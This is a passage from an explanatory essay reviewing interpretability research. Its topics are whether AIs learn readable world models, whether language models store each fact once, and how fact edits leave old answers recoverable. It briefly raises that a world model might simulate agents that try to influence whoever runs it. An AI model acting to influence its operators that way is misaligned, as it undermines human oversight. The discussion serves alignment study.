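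Ruthenis thinks the specialised parts of an AI are in the same position. The facts a planner will need can't be predicted, so it has to be able to use any concept in the world model. The concepts should therefore have a consistent format, and people who worked out that format could read all of them without deciphering each one separately.

On this view, interpreting a world model is like reading programs in an unfamiliar programming language. The language may be hard to learn, but after that every program is readable. Ruthenis expects an AI's heuristics, such as "turn back if there is smoke", to be more like programs that someone made by randomly altering machine code until they worked. Each heuristic has to take in concepts and put out actions, but no other part of the AI depends on the steps in between, so each one may work differently. Plans are an intermediate case, because an AI has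 to be able to read the plans it made earlier, but their format may be more complicated than that of concepts and less similar to anything in a human mind.

This argument supports a stable code for each concept better than it supports a single code for all concepts. A network could always encode "tree" in one way and "river" in another, and its other parts could learn both codes. Ruthenis predicted in an earlier post that each heuristic will connect to the world model in its own way. The case for a single format therefore depends mainly on the planner, which Ruthenis suspects may appear only in more capable AIs. The evidence from GPT-J is mixed, since Hernandez and colleagues' linear maps worked for some relations but not for others.

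A network may not have clearly separate parts. One commenter, who had spent five years reading the code of the database program MySQL, pointed to a function of more than 1,500 lines that uses hundreds of variables. The commenter argued that two decades of optimisation had produced it, and that optimisation takes the easiest shortcut, even if it crosses the boundaries between modules. Another commenter replied that the function's comments divide it into five phases and that even its complicated conditions use only a few variables each. The worry is reasonable, because training a network is also a search for whatever works, but one database function is weak evidence either way.

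### Whether an AI needs a world model at all

Ruthenis also has to show that an AI would learn a world model at all, and for this he relies on a theorem from Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the original theorem in 1970 in "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System". Wentworth objects that their definition of a model is too weak, because a regulator that sees the system's state directly and copies it to its output would count as one.

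In Wentworth's version, the information arrives in two stages. The forest AI sees a photo $x$ of a hillside, stores a summary $M(x)$, and no longer has the photo when it learns what its task is. Suppose that treating the hillside for a disease costs $65 and saves $100 if the trees really are diseased. If one photo makes disease 60% likely and another makes it 70% likely, the AI should treat the hillside only after seeing the second. The two summaries must therefore differ. If there is a task like this for every pair of photos that justify different beliefs, the AI can never give such a pair the same summary. But two photos that justify the same beliefs never call for different actions, so an AI that stores as little as possible will give them the same summary. Writing $S$ for the state of the hillside, we get

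$$M(x) = M(x') \quad \text{exactly when} \quad P(S \mid x) = P(S \mid x')$$

The summary therefore corresponds one-to-one with what the AI should believe about the hillside, so it is reasonable to call the summary a model. Ruthenis applies this to machine learning by treating the training data as the photo, the weights as the summary, and whatever the AI observes during use as the task.

The theorem assumes that the AI always makes the best decision, that it stores no more than it needs, and that its possible tasks are varied enough to make every difference in belief matter. Real networks make mistakes and memorise useless strings. An AI's tasks may also be too narrow, since one that only has to report whether a hillside has any trees could store a single bit. A critic commenting on Ruthenis's later *synthesizing standalone world models part 4 metaphysical* suggests that the theorem may fail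 for an agent that doesn't have to be ready for every possible task.

The theorem also doesn't specify how the AI encodes the summary, which could be a tidy list of concepts or an unreadable jumble as long as it corresponds to the right beliefs. *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (Thobani, 2024) makes a stronger objection. It argues that the original theorem and a related principle define an internal model so broadly that the definition covers systems that don't use one. Wentworth's version is less vulnerable to this objection because the AI has to store the information before it knows the task.

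A newer theorem does not require perfect decisions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue sequences of up to $n$ sub-goals and succeeds at least $1 - \delta$ times as often as the best possible agent. Let $P$ be the probability that an action has a certain outcome, such as a seedling surviving after the agent plants it. Researchers can estimate $P$ from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

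$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The method is to give the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and see which one it pursues. In a simplified version, the agent would bet on whether more or fewer than $k$ out of 50 seedlings will survive, and the survival rate implied by its behaviour could be estimated from the value of $k$ at which it changes sides. If half of all seedlings survive and the agent handles 51 sub-goals as well as possible, the error in this estimate is at most 0.1. If the agent succeeds only a quarter as often as the best agent, the limit rises to 0.2.

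Richens and colleagues assume that the agent sees the full state of a finite world whose probabilities never change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their world. Neither theorem applies to every agent. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent cares only about the immediate result of its next action, its choices need not reveal anything about the world's probabilities.

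These results are good evidence that capable agents must have information about how the world works. But they don't show that an AI has a distinct world model, which Ruthenis's argument requires. They concern what researchers can infer from an agent's behaviour, and a huge collection of separate reflexes could produce the same behaviour.

### What people could do with a readable world model

Suppose the engineers have found the forest AI's concept of a living tree. Ruthenis describes several ways to use it.

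Engineers could keep the AI and change its goal, which *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* calls retargeting the search. This works only if the AI has a general procedure for working out how to reach any goal and the engineers can find it. They could then replace "green pixels" with "living trees" and leave the rest of the AI as it is. They could also train the AI further, with a reward based on its own concept of a tree.

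Another option is to keep the world model, discard everything else and train a new policy on it. The new policy would not inherit any goals the old AI had learned. But training would still favor the easiest way to raise the number of trees according to the model, so the policy could learn to exploit any mistake in the model's concept of a tree.

Engineers could instead write the search procedure themselves, which would give them more control over how the AI makes decisions. Ruthenis thinks this procedure may be fairly simple once a good world model exists, since most of the difficulty is in the knowledge. The most cautious option is to use the model only for reference, for example to find out which seedlings would survive a drought. Without a policy for gathering new information, the model's knowledge would not grow after the engineers extracted it.

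Trees are an easy case, but controlling a very capable AI would require a concept such as human values, corrigibility (roughly, a willingness to accept correction) or what someone meant by an instruction. Ruthenis doubts that people's values are coherent enough to form a clear concept but is more hopeful about what someone meant by an instruction, because anyone who could translate an AI's concepts into human ones would know what a correct translation is and could build it into how the AI interprets instructions. The AI would then take "Restore the forest" to mean what the company meant by it. One commenter was very optimistic about finding concepts like "chair" but very pessimistic about values, because nothing in the methods for building world models seemed likely to capture values reliably.

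Another commenter objected that two AIs with the same concepts can want very different things. Ruthenis agrees that knowing what a tree is doesn't make an AI care about trees. That is why all but the last of these proposals include a step that attaches a goal to the concept.

### Missing, duplicated and fuzzy concepts

Ruthenis grants that current language models don't seem to have a unified world model. One sign is the one-directional Eiffel Tower edit, and another is that editing a fact about cheese doesn't change what a model "believes" about particular cheeses. Ruthenis suggests that either researchers haven't found the unified model yet or AIs need one only when they become more capable, and thinks the truth is a mixture of the two.

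The second explanation has some logic to it. An AI that plays chess with people and argues with them on separate occasions could model the two activities separately. If it does both at once with the same person, it has to connect what it knows about each, because a heated argument might explain a bad move. However, this explanation makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because defenders of the hypothesis can blame any failure on the AI being too weak. The explanation does at least predict that edits should spread to related facts more reliably in today's much stronger models than in GPT-2 and GPT-J.

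A model might also have several concepts that each roughly match a human one. Ruthenis points out that people can be grouped by country, profession or political movement, and that these groupings are all useful but don't fit into a single hierarchy. Similarly, a forester might only count trunks above a certain height as trees, while a botanist would include seedlings and a carbon trader would care about the mass of wood. All three would agree that an ordinary oak is a tree, but an AI that single-mindedly pursued one of their concepts could produce a forest that the other two people would consider a failure.

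When a commenter raised this problem, Ruthenis accepted that it might apply to human values but expected the other targets to be more definite. Ruthenis replied that if they weren't, the natural abstraction hypothesis would be false, and the essay assumes it is true. This shows how much depends on the hypothesis, but it doesn't answer the objection. *The pointer resolution problem* argues that even if a weak version of the hypothesis is true, an AI's concepts for the things we care about could be very fuzzy.

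What an AI models also depends on its training. In Ruthenis's own example, an AI learning to drive will notice rain clouds because they affect visibility but has no reason to learn about planes. The forest AI may likewise learn what healthy leaves look like from above and nothing about roots. The commenter concluded that people can't take an arbitrary AI and expect to find a suitable goal in it, because they also have to influence what it learns. Ruthenis agreed that an AI learns only the concepts it has a use for, but thought the commenter took this too far. The commenter seems right at least about narrowly trained AIs, since by the theorem Ruthenis relies on, an efficient AI discards whatever doesn't affect its decisions.

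### Building a readable world model from scratch

By September 2025, Ruthenis was working on a different plan, which avoids deciphering a neural network. *Research Agenda* proposes building a world model that people can read from the start, with no agent attached. People would use it to find knowledge that could make advanced AI safer, such as a solution to alignment or a way to enhance human intelligence.

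The main idea is compression. If $H$ is the number of bits needed to describe something and $I$ is the amount of information that two things have in common, then

$$H(X, Y) = H(X) + H(Y) - I(X; Y)$$

If two trees take 100 bits each to describe and 60 of those bits are the same, describing them separately takes 200 bits, but describing the shared part only once reduces the total to 140. Ruthenis argues that the shortest description of a large, varied dataset would avoid repetition in this way at every level, with a general concept of a tree, then particular species, then individual trees. To keep the result readable, the compression program would measure length in a language people understand, such as Python. If an unfamiliar language were more efficient, the program would have to define it in Python first, and the shortest definition should consist of simple steps people could follow.

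A commenter on the fourth part of the series pointed out that the shortest description of the universe might not mention trees, because the laws of physics and the initial conditions would be enough to generate everything else. Ruthenis conceded that the original argument failed. Ruthenis then suggested that predicting further into the future requires ever more precise initial conditions, so it might eventually take fewer bits to describe the trees directly, but called this reasoning "pretty raw". The objection is weaker for a limited set of photos or texts, because nobody could work out the initial state of the universe from them.

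Another critic cited a 2006 theorem by Shane Legg that powerful predictors must be complex. Ruthenis replied that something complex can still be easy to navigate. For example, anyone can look up a Wikipedia article and follow its links, even though nobody can keep all of Wikipedia in mind.

Other critics doubt that a world model can do without an agent. One argued that there is no limit to what could be learned about even the wrinkles in a shirt, so something has to *want* certain knowledge to decide what is worth learning. Ruthenis would leave that decision to the people who choose the data. Another danger is that an accurate model of the world would have to simulate the people and AIs in it, some of whom might try to influence whoever was running the model. Ruthenis takes this seriously and suggests using only data about subjects such as physics and biology. The critic who raised the danger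 replied that agents affect nearly everything we observe, so leaving them out could make the model very unreliable.

The plan is also a long way from a working system. Ruthenis divides it into three problems. The first is to learn a concept from many examples of it, and Ruthenis considers the theory for this well developed. The second is to recognise a concept when it appears in a new place, such as a tree that occupies different pixels in each photo. The third is to sort raw data into sets of examples. The first two depend on each other, because learning what a tree is requires examples of trees, and finding those examples requires some idea of what a tree is. Solving the third is supposed to break this circle. Ruthenis had only preliminary ideas about how to solve it, but still thought that three to five years might be enough for the whole project. A researcher who works on inferring programs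 from data called the goal "a distant point on a nearly blank map" and noted that the field had pursued similar ideas for decades.

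## Whether each fact is stored once and in one place

A conventional database holds one record for the capital of France, and every query about it reads that record. Changing the record changes every answer that depends on it, and deleting the record removes the fact from the database. People often describe language models as knowledge bases, and researchers can test what this comparison implies. The best place to edit a fact should be the place where researchers locate it by tracing, and an edit should take effect however someone asks about the fact. Removing the record should impair the model's answers to every kind of question about the fact, and no other part of the network should be able to supply the answer. Once the model has learned the fact in training, it should also be able to use it for any task it can already do.

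### Where tracing points and where edits work

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Peter Hase and colleagues tested the first prediction on 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. They used causal tracing to measure how much each layer contributed to each fact. They then installed a false answer at different layers with ROME, which rewrites a single MLP layer. If $p$ is the probability of the false answer, their measure of success was the share of the possible increase that the edit achieved:

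$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

Edits at layer 6, which ROME uses by default in GPT-J, scored 99% on average, even though tracing placed many of the facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Facts with a strong tracing effect at layer 6 were very slightly harder to edit there (a correlation of −0.13), though they should have been easier. In most layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

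These figures make tracing look slightly worse than it is, because ROME scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left more for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. The result for erasure fits the database comparison least well, since anyone deleting a record would expect to have to find it first.

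They suggest this is because many layers could store a given fact and some happen to. Every layer adds to the residual stream, so a strong enough addition in one layer can override what several others contribute.

### What an edit leaves behind

An edited fact also looks different inside the model. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) describes a tool that applies the model's final step to the output of each layer, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. For "Elon Musk was born in", the unedited model's top prediction was "South" from layer 42. After a ROME edit changed the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was already the top prediction at layer 24. If the edit had replaced the old record, the new answer should have appeared at about the same depth as the old one.

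That is a single example, but in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) found something similar across thousands of edits. They looked for one set of weights whose removal would undo any edit made with ROME or with MEMIT, its counterpart for large batches. They used 3,000 edits to train a *mask*, which marks each weight in the edited layer to be kept or set to zero, and then applied it to edits of other facts. After ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, the model preferred the original answer 0.2% of the time. Zeroing a tenth of the layer's weights raised this to 82%. Across three models and both methods, masking restored the original answer for 68 to 82% of the new edits.

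The mask can't contain the answers to facts it wasn't trained on, so information about those facts must have survived the edit. Holmov and colleagues conclude that an edit writes such a strong signal that later attention heads attend to it too much, and the original answer no longer reaches the output. In GPT-2 XL, edited answers had an average probability of 0.87, compared with 0.045 for the original answers before editing.

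Still, this doesn't prove that another layer held a second copy. ROME adds a new output for the subject and cancels the layer's old one, and zeroing a tenth of the weights may simply disrupt that cancellation. In either case, the edit suppressed the old answer but did not erase it.

*Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that edited facts also survive further training less well than facts from the original training. The paper suggests that ordinary facts are spread over more layers because they appeared in many different wordings during training. This hypothesis fits what Hase and colleagues found.

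### Edits that do not reach related facts

When a footballer changes clubs, other facts change too, such as the league they play in. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a test of 5,000 edits to check for such consequences. If a model is edited to give the musician Prince a new sibling, it should then name Prince as that person's sibling. It should also include the new sibling when asked about "Prince Roger Nelson" or the founder of Paisley Park Records, who are both Prince. Its answers about Prince's sister Tyka and his mother should stay the same.

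Cohen and colleagues tested three editing methods on five models. The methods did poorly on most of these criteria, although they did better on larger models. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than any of the methods that changed weights. The models could therefore draw many of the inferences when the prompt contained the fact.

Some of these failures would also occur in a real database. If it stored a footballer's club and country of residence in separate records, updating the first would leave the second out of date. Questions that use the edited fact as an intermediate step are a fairer test, but language models are bad at two-step questions even without editing. The clearest evidence comes from asking for the edited fact in reverse. *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (2023) found that most editing methods have serious problems with this.

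### Facts that work in one direction

The same problem appears in ordinary training. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", each worded 30 ways. The largest model was right 96.7% of the time when given the description and asked for the name, the order used in training, but only 0.1% of the time when given the name and asked for the description. For facts trained with the name first, the correct name was no more probable, given the description, than a random name from the training set.

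The effect was milder for real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could identify the celebrity from the parent's name only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in the training text. Berglund and colleagues also found that models easily reverse a fact when it is in the prompt.

The reversal curse seems to refute the idea of a single record, but a single record could produce it. In a simple associative memory, $W = \sum_i v_i k_i^T$, multiplying $W$ by the key for France returns the value for Paris. The same matrix also contains the way back. If the values are at right angles to each other and have length 1, then

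$$W^T v_{\text{Paris}} = \sum_i k_i \,(v_i \cdot v_{\text{Paris}}) = k_{\text{France}}$$

But a transformer never multiplies by $W^T$ when it runs, so it can't use the record in this direction. A printed phone book has the same limitation because it contains the owner of every number but is sorted by name. So the reversal curse rules out a record that the model can use to answer any question about the fact, but it is weaker evidence about how many records there are.

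Other training methods can reduce the curse. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models to restore hidden words, so the models sometimes had to predict the first-named entity from what followed it. On facts about fictional celebrities, two versions of this training gave 86.4% and 45.0% accuracy in the reverse direction. Accuracy fell to 0% when the training never hid the first-named entity. So the models needed practice predicting that entity and did not infer the reverse from the forward fact.

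Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the activations at the answer position for each fact and its reverse. The two were far apart, which they take as a sign that the model had stored two entries. But the model is about to produce a different word in each case, so its activations at that position would probably differ even if both answers came from one entry.

Two results show that the reversal curse depends on more than the order in which a model reads. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, raised a billion-parameter model's reverse accuracy from near zero to 50% by changing only the fine-tuning data. Conversely, *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that even in models that can fill in missing words in any order, an edit fitted to one direction can fail in the other. Its remedy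 is to fit the edit in both directions.

### Several paths to the same answer

Hochman and colleagues measured how early LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B finish looking up a fact, and also searched for layers before that point that they could leave out. One of their prompts was "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model completes with "German".

They left a layer out by giving it the activations from a matching prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. In their example, the model produced "English" when they fed Merkel's initial vector straight into layer 5, but "German" when they fed it into layer 4, so layer 4 became the first step of the path. The output of layer 4 could then go straight into layer 8. The search continued, skipping as many layers as possible each time, until the vector led the model to produce the correct answer.

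A second search could use layers all the way to the end of the model. It usually found a different path for the same fact:

| Result for 2,000 facts per model | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of the first path, counting the initial embedding | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| First paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with a different alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
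| Average length of the alternative path | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| Average layer where the alternative path ends | 13.9 | 18.1 |

For about a third of the facts in each model, joining the start of one path to the end of the other also gave the right answer. The vector at the end of a path was often not enough on its own. When Hochman and colleagues supplied only this vector to the later layers, LLaMA failed on 44.5% of facts and Qwen on 56.1%, partly because some earlier layers also pass information to later words.

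This may explain why tracing is a poor guide to editing. If recall takes several necessary steps, an edit can work by changing the vector at any of them, even one where the fact isn't stored. Such a step might only prepare for the lookup or convert its result into a usable form.

The alternative paths are weaker evidence of duplicate storage. A path counts as an alternative if it differs from the first one at all, so the two can share the layer that supplies the fact. The experiment also skips layers only at the words of the entity's name, while the rest of the prompt still passes through the whole model. Hochman and colleagues say it is unclear whether a model uses the alternative paths when nobody interferes with it. Their results are still strong evidence against the idea that one layer holds everything needed for a fact.

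### Different parameters for different kinds of question

If a model stores each fact only once, the format of the question shouldn't matter as long as the model can handle it. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested this on 230 facts in six formats, including sentence completion, open questions, multiple choice and judging whether a statement is true. They ran the test on 105 training checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B.

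Let $E(f,t)$ be the first checkpoint at which the model reliably gets fact $f$ right in format $t$. Let $E(f,\bar{t})$ be the first at which it gets $f$ right in any other format, and $E(\cdot,t)$ the first at which it gets at least a quarter of all the facts right in format $t$. A shared record predicts

$$E(f,t) \le \max\big(E(f,\bar{t}),\; E(\cdot,t)\big)$$

For example, if the model can complete "The capital city of France is" at checkpoint 10 and can answer multiple-choice questions from checkpoint 15, it should pick Paris when given choices by then. This prediction failed in 47.9% of 1,031 cases, and in 50.3% of cases for a model with 32 billion parameters.

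A quarter of the facts is a low threshold for competence, so some of these failures may have happened because the model was still bad at the format. Facts also carried over better from some formats than from others. When the model first learned a fact in a format where it had to produce the answer, the fact appeared on time in most other formats in 40 to 90% of cases. When it first learned the fact through multiple choice, or through a task where it had to identify the wrong option, the rate was 3 to 42%. This may be because choosing the right option often doesn't require knowing the answer well enough to recall it.

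A statistical analysis of the finished 7B model avoids the cut-off problem. How well the model knew a fact, regardless of format, explained 35% of the variation in the log probability of right answers. The specific combination of fact and format explained another 23%. That second figure would be high if the model kept one shared record of each fact, but it is still smaller than the share explained by the fact itself.

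Elhelo and colleagues then searched for the parameters responsible, using instruction-tuned OLMo-2 and Gemma-2 models. For each combination of fact and format, they trained a mask to select a small set of MLP neurons and attention heads. They trained the mask so that removing the set would make the model fail on that fact in that format, without affecting the same fact in other formats or other facts in the same format. For the official languages of countries in OLMo-2-7B, removal lowered accuracy on the target by 29 to 89%, depending on the format, and on everything else by at most 8%.

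They required the sets for different formats to have no components in common, but dropping this rule made little difference. The neurons selected for the same fact in two formats overlapped by only 0.05, on a scale where 1 means identical sets. Random sets from the same layers overlapped by 0.004, so the two formats did share a small core of neurons.

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, known as *chain-of-thought*, it seems to draw on several of these sets. In Gemma-2-9B, on questions about which country a landmark is in, removing a format's own set lowered accuracy by 20 to 72% when the model answered directly, but by only 12 to 30% when it reasoned first. Removing whichever other format's set did the most harm lowered accuracy by at most 8% for direct answers and by 11 to 31% for answers with reasoning. This helps explain why reasoning lets models recall facts that they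 otherwise can't.

### Separate stores or separate routes

The masks might have removed separate copies of a fact, or separate routes to one shared copy. Elhelo and colleagues argue against the second possibility. If each format had its own general route to a shared store, removing the route would damage every fact in that format, and removing part of the store would damage the fact in every format. The masks caused neither kind of damage, so whatever they removed was specific to one fact in one format. Elhelo and colleagues add that a route this specific encodes which fact it serves, so it makes no difference whether we call it storage.

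This matters for editing, because a route can encode which country a question is about without encoding the country's capital. The masks' training also steers them away from anything shared, because it penalises damage to other formats. Suppose a shared store adds 3 points to the score of "Paris" in every format, another component adds 1 point in multiple choice only, and "Paris" needs 3.5 points to win in multiple choice. Removing the extra component makes the model fail only at multiple choice, even though three-quarters of the support for "Paris" there came from the shared store, which a mask could never select.

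One result seems to conflict with this example. When Elhelo and colleagues replaced the country's name with meaningless letters and restored only the selected components' activations, the model recovered 69 to 102% of the lost accuracy on the target. The extra component's single point in the example would not be enough for such a large recovery. But the restored activations may have carried enough information to identify the country, and shared layers could then have looked up the answer.

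There is also direct evidence for something shared. Yona and colleagues found single neurons in Qwen2.5-7B that suggest questions about an entity share an entry point. In another experiment, *Physics of Language Models* trained models on invented biographies, then fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. A model that had memorised the biographies almost perfectly could answer hardly any of the new questions, even after seeing each person 1,350 times. But when the biographies presented each person's facts in varied ways, the fine-tuned models did better on the other half. They can't have had a separate record of those people for answering questions, because they had never been asked about them, so they must have used what they stored from the biographies.

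*Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) gives theoretical support for this. It proves, for a simplified model, that fine-tuning can make stored facts available in a new format without revisiting every fact, but it must cover enough of the relations and sentence patterns through which the model first learned them. With too little coverage, the weights can still store facts that the model can't produce in the new format.

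A model therefore most likely stores much of a fact in a form it can use across several formats, along with components that matter for only some of them. The masks are good evidence for these format-specific components but can't show how much of the fact is shared across formats.

### Facts that a model memorises but cannot use

A model can memorise a fact during fine-tuning and still fail to use it in reasoning. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, fine-tuned models on facts the models did not already know, taken from biomedical and academic databases. For example, a model learned that the protein IGFBP3 is expressed in embryos and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. It then had to name a drug that targets a protein expressed in embryos. Qwen2.5-7B memorised 99.6% of the biomedical facts but correctly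 answered only 12.4% of these two-step questions.

The researchers then copied the vector for the entity named in the question from one layer into another layer of the same model, on the same question. This added no new information, but accuracy rose to 50.4% with the best choice of layers. Accuracy was 19.4% when they copied a vector from an unrelated fact, and 39.0% when they asked the model to reason step by step. Copying worked best from an early or late layer into a middle one. Dai, Rao and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning stores new facts where the model can use them for simple recall, but that the facts don't reach the middle layers, where facts are combined. Once the model has memorised the facts, its training error is almost zero, so further training does little to move them.

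The 50.4% is an upper limit, because the researchers chose the layers by checking which ones produced the right answer. But their explanation also led to a training method that doesn't require choosing layers for each question. The method trains the model to make an entity's vector in a middle layer more like its vector in a later one. This nearly doubled accuracy on two-step questions in two smaller Qwen models and raised it by about a fifth in two LLaMA models, with no loss of memorised facts. These results support the explanation better than the copying experiment alone does.

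Facts from the original training can also differ in how usable they are. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes "active" facts, which help a model make new inferences, from "inert" ones, which it can only recall. In one test, a model learned to answer "crab" for Paris and was then tested on whether it would give the same answer for Munich. Such inferences were predicted better by how well a linear method could read the relevant facts before fine-tuning than by how well the model could recall them.

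### What this means for editing and deletion

Deleting a fact requires more than changing the model's answer, because the old answer must also be impossible to recover. Suppose a developer edits a model so that it no longer gives someone's private address when asked. The model might still reveal the address in response to a multiple-choice question or after reasoning step by step. Anyone who can download the weights could also try to recover it with a mask like the one that Holmov and colleagues trained. Rewording the original question would not detect these problems, so a test of deletion also has to include other question formats, reversed questions, written reasoning and attempts to restore the fact from the weights.

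A network can nevertheless learn something much closer to a single record. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, trained language models on a dataset of relations, and some of the models developed a *bilinear* structure. In a structure of this kind, a matrix $M_r$ represents a relation $r$ and scores how well a subject $s$ and an object $o$ fit it:

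$$s^T M_r\, o = o^T M_r^T s$$

The two sides are equal, so the same matrix can serve questions in both directions. An edit to one fact carried over to its reverse and to facts that logically depend on it only in models with this structure.

To make it credible again that ordinary language models store each fact once and in one place, researchers would need a similar result in a model trained on general text. After they changed a few weights using one wording of one fact, the model's answer would have to change in every format, in both directions, and in questions that use the fact as a step. They would then have to search for masks and alternative paths that bring back the old answer, and find none.

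## Whether stored facts form a map of how things are related

Even if a model stores parts of a fact in several places, its facts could be arranged in a way that makes them easy to read. Anyone can measure the distance between two stations on a railway map, even if the map doesn't list it. If a network arranged its knowledge like this, people could work out the arrangement once and then read many facts from it, including some that never appeared in the training text. That would support Ruthenis's hope of reading everything an AI knows about the world. If the network stores each fact separately, learning to read one reveals little about the rest.

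### Lookup tables and maps

*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) studies this question with graphs. A graph consists of *nodes* and *edges* that join some of them. The nodes could be stations, with each edge representing the fact that two stations are next to each other. A network that has memorised the graph should give node $v$ a high score after node $u$ whenever an edge joins them.

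If $\phi(u)$ is the embedding of $u$, an associative memory calculates the score as

$$\text{score}(u, v) = \phi(u)^T\, W\, \phi(v)$$

The embeddings are arbitrary, so the matrix $W$ has to hold all the edges, as in a Hebbian memory. Two nodes get a high score only if an edge joins them. A *geometric memory* does without the matrix:

$$\text{score}(u, v) = \phi(u)^T \phi(v)$$

In this case, the embeddings themselves have to encode the graph's edges. Noroozizadeh and colleagues call the memory geometric if the scores also reflect how close two nodes are in the whole graph, even when no edge joins them.

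Embeddings can record which nodes share an edge without recording how far apart the other nodes are. Suppose three nodes in a line have the embeddings (1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Each node has an overlap of 1 with its neighbours, but the two end nodes have an overlap of 0, the same as two nodes with no path between them. So a network could store its facts in its embeddings without having anything like a map.

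### The path-star experiment

A *path-star* graph has a central node with several separate arms of equal length. A small one might have node 0 at the centre and the arms 4–7–2, 9–1–5 and 3–8–6. The nodes are numbered arbitrarily, so you can't tell from the numbers which nodes are on the same arm.

The network memorises all nine edges as pairs, such as "3 8" and "8 6", in both directions. It is also trained to find paths on most of the arms. Given the end node 2, it has to produce the path from the centre, which starts with 4, and given 5, the path that starts with 9. The test uses an arm whose full path did not appear in training. Given that arm's end node, 6, the network has to produce a path that starts with 3.

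With a lookup table, the network would have to find that 8 comes before 6, and then that 3 comes before 8. This procedure is easy to describe but should be very hard to learn, because training only shows whether the final answer was right. Ten steps with two possible operations each would give 1,024 combinations. Getting nine steps right would produce no better answers than getting none right, so training could not improve the procedure gradually.

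A map makes the problem much easier. Suppose that 3, 8 and 6 all have embeddings close to (0, 0, 1), while the nodes on the other two arms have embeddings close to (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) respectively. The network then only has to compare 6 with the three nodes next to the centre. The score is about 1 for 3 and about 0 for 4 and 9. The comparison takes one step however long the arms are.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues used graphs with 5,000 or 10,000 arms and path lengths of up to 10. They trained on 75% of the paths and tested on the rest. In the hardest version, they trained the network only on the first node after the centre, so the rest of the path couldn't provide hints. Accuracy on unseen paths reached 100% in the best case and was far above chance (one in several thousand) in the others. Mamba, a type of network without attention, also succeeded. When the researchers put the graph in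 the prompt instead, transformers stayed at chance with as few as two arms.

In the trained networks, the first and last nodes of an arm had more similar embeddings than nodes from different arms. There is some indirect evidence that the networks used this arrangement. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues froze the embeddings at their random starting values, a transformer failed to learn the task in 50,000 passes through the data, which shows that learning the embeddings matters. A more direct test would be to move a single node's embedding to another arm's cluster and check whether the answer changed to match.

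### Why a network would learn a map

Networks trained only on the edges also arranged their nodes by path, so the arrangement doesn't depend on practice at finding paths. With a little further training, these networks could learn to find paths, though their accuracy soon fell again.

The network also seems to have room for a lookup table. Small networks with frozen random embeddings memorised every edge of the small graphs they were given, yet the same networks formed a map when their embeddings were free to change. A lookup table isn't harder to find, since wide networks learned one in two training steps, compared with about a hundred for a map. It isn't much longer to write down than a map either, because a path-star graph has about as many edges as nodes. The researchers calculated that it is at most twice as complex.

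What remains is a tendency called *spectral bias*. Consider the arm 3–8–6 on its own, and let $A$ be a matrix with a 1 for every pair of nodes that an edge joins. Any such matrix is a sum of simpler patterns, one for each of its eigenvectors. Here are $A$ and its strongest positive pattern, with rows and columns in the order 3, 8, 6:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{pattern} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.35 & 0.50 & 0.35 \\ 0.50 & 0.71 & 0.50 \\ 0.35 & 0.50 & 0.35 \end{pmatrix}$$

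Nodes 3 and 6 never appear together in training, so their entry in $A$ is 0, but in the strongest pattern it is 0.35. The other patterns cancel this out, so a network that learned every pattern in full would store only the edges. A network that learns mainly the strongest patterns also captures which nodes are connected by longer routes, but it stores the edges less exactly and may associate nodes that have no direct connection.

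Noroozizadeh and colleagues found this bias in a minimal network that has embeddings and no layers in between. (Their analysis uses the graph Laplacian, a close relative of $A$.) The network learned mainly the strongest patterns even though it had room for all of them. They can partly explain why, but such a network can't hold an ordinary lookup table, so their explanation doesn't show why deeper networks tend to learn a map rather than a table. The transformers' maps were also messier than the minimal network's, so transformers may use a mixture of the two.

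### How far the result extends

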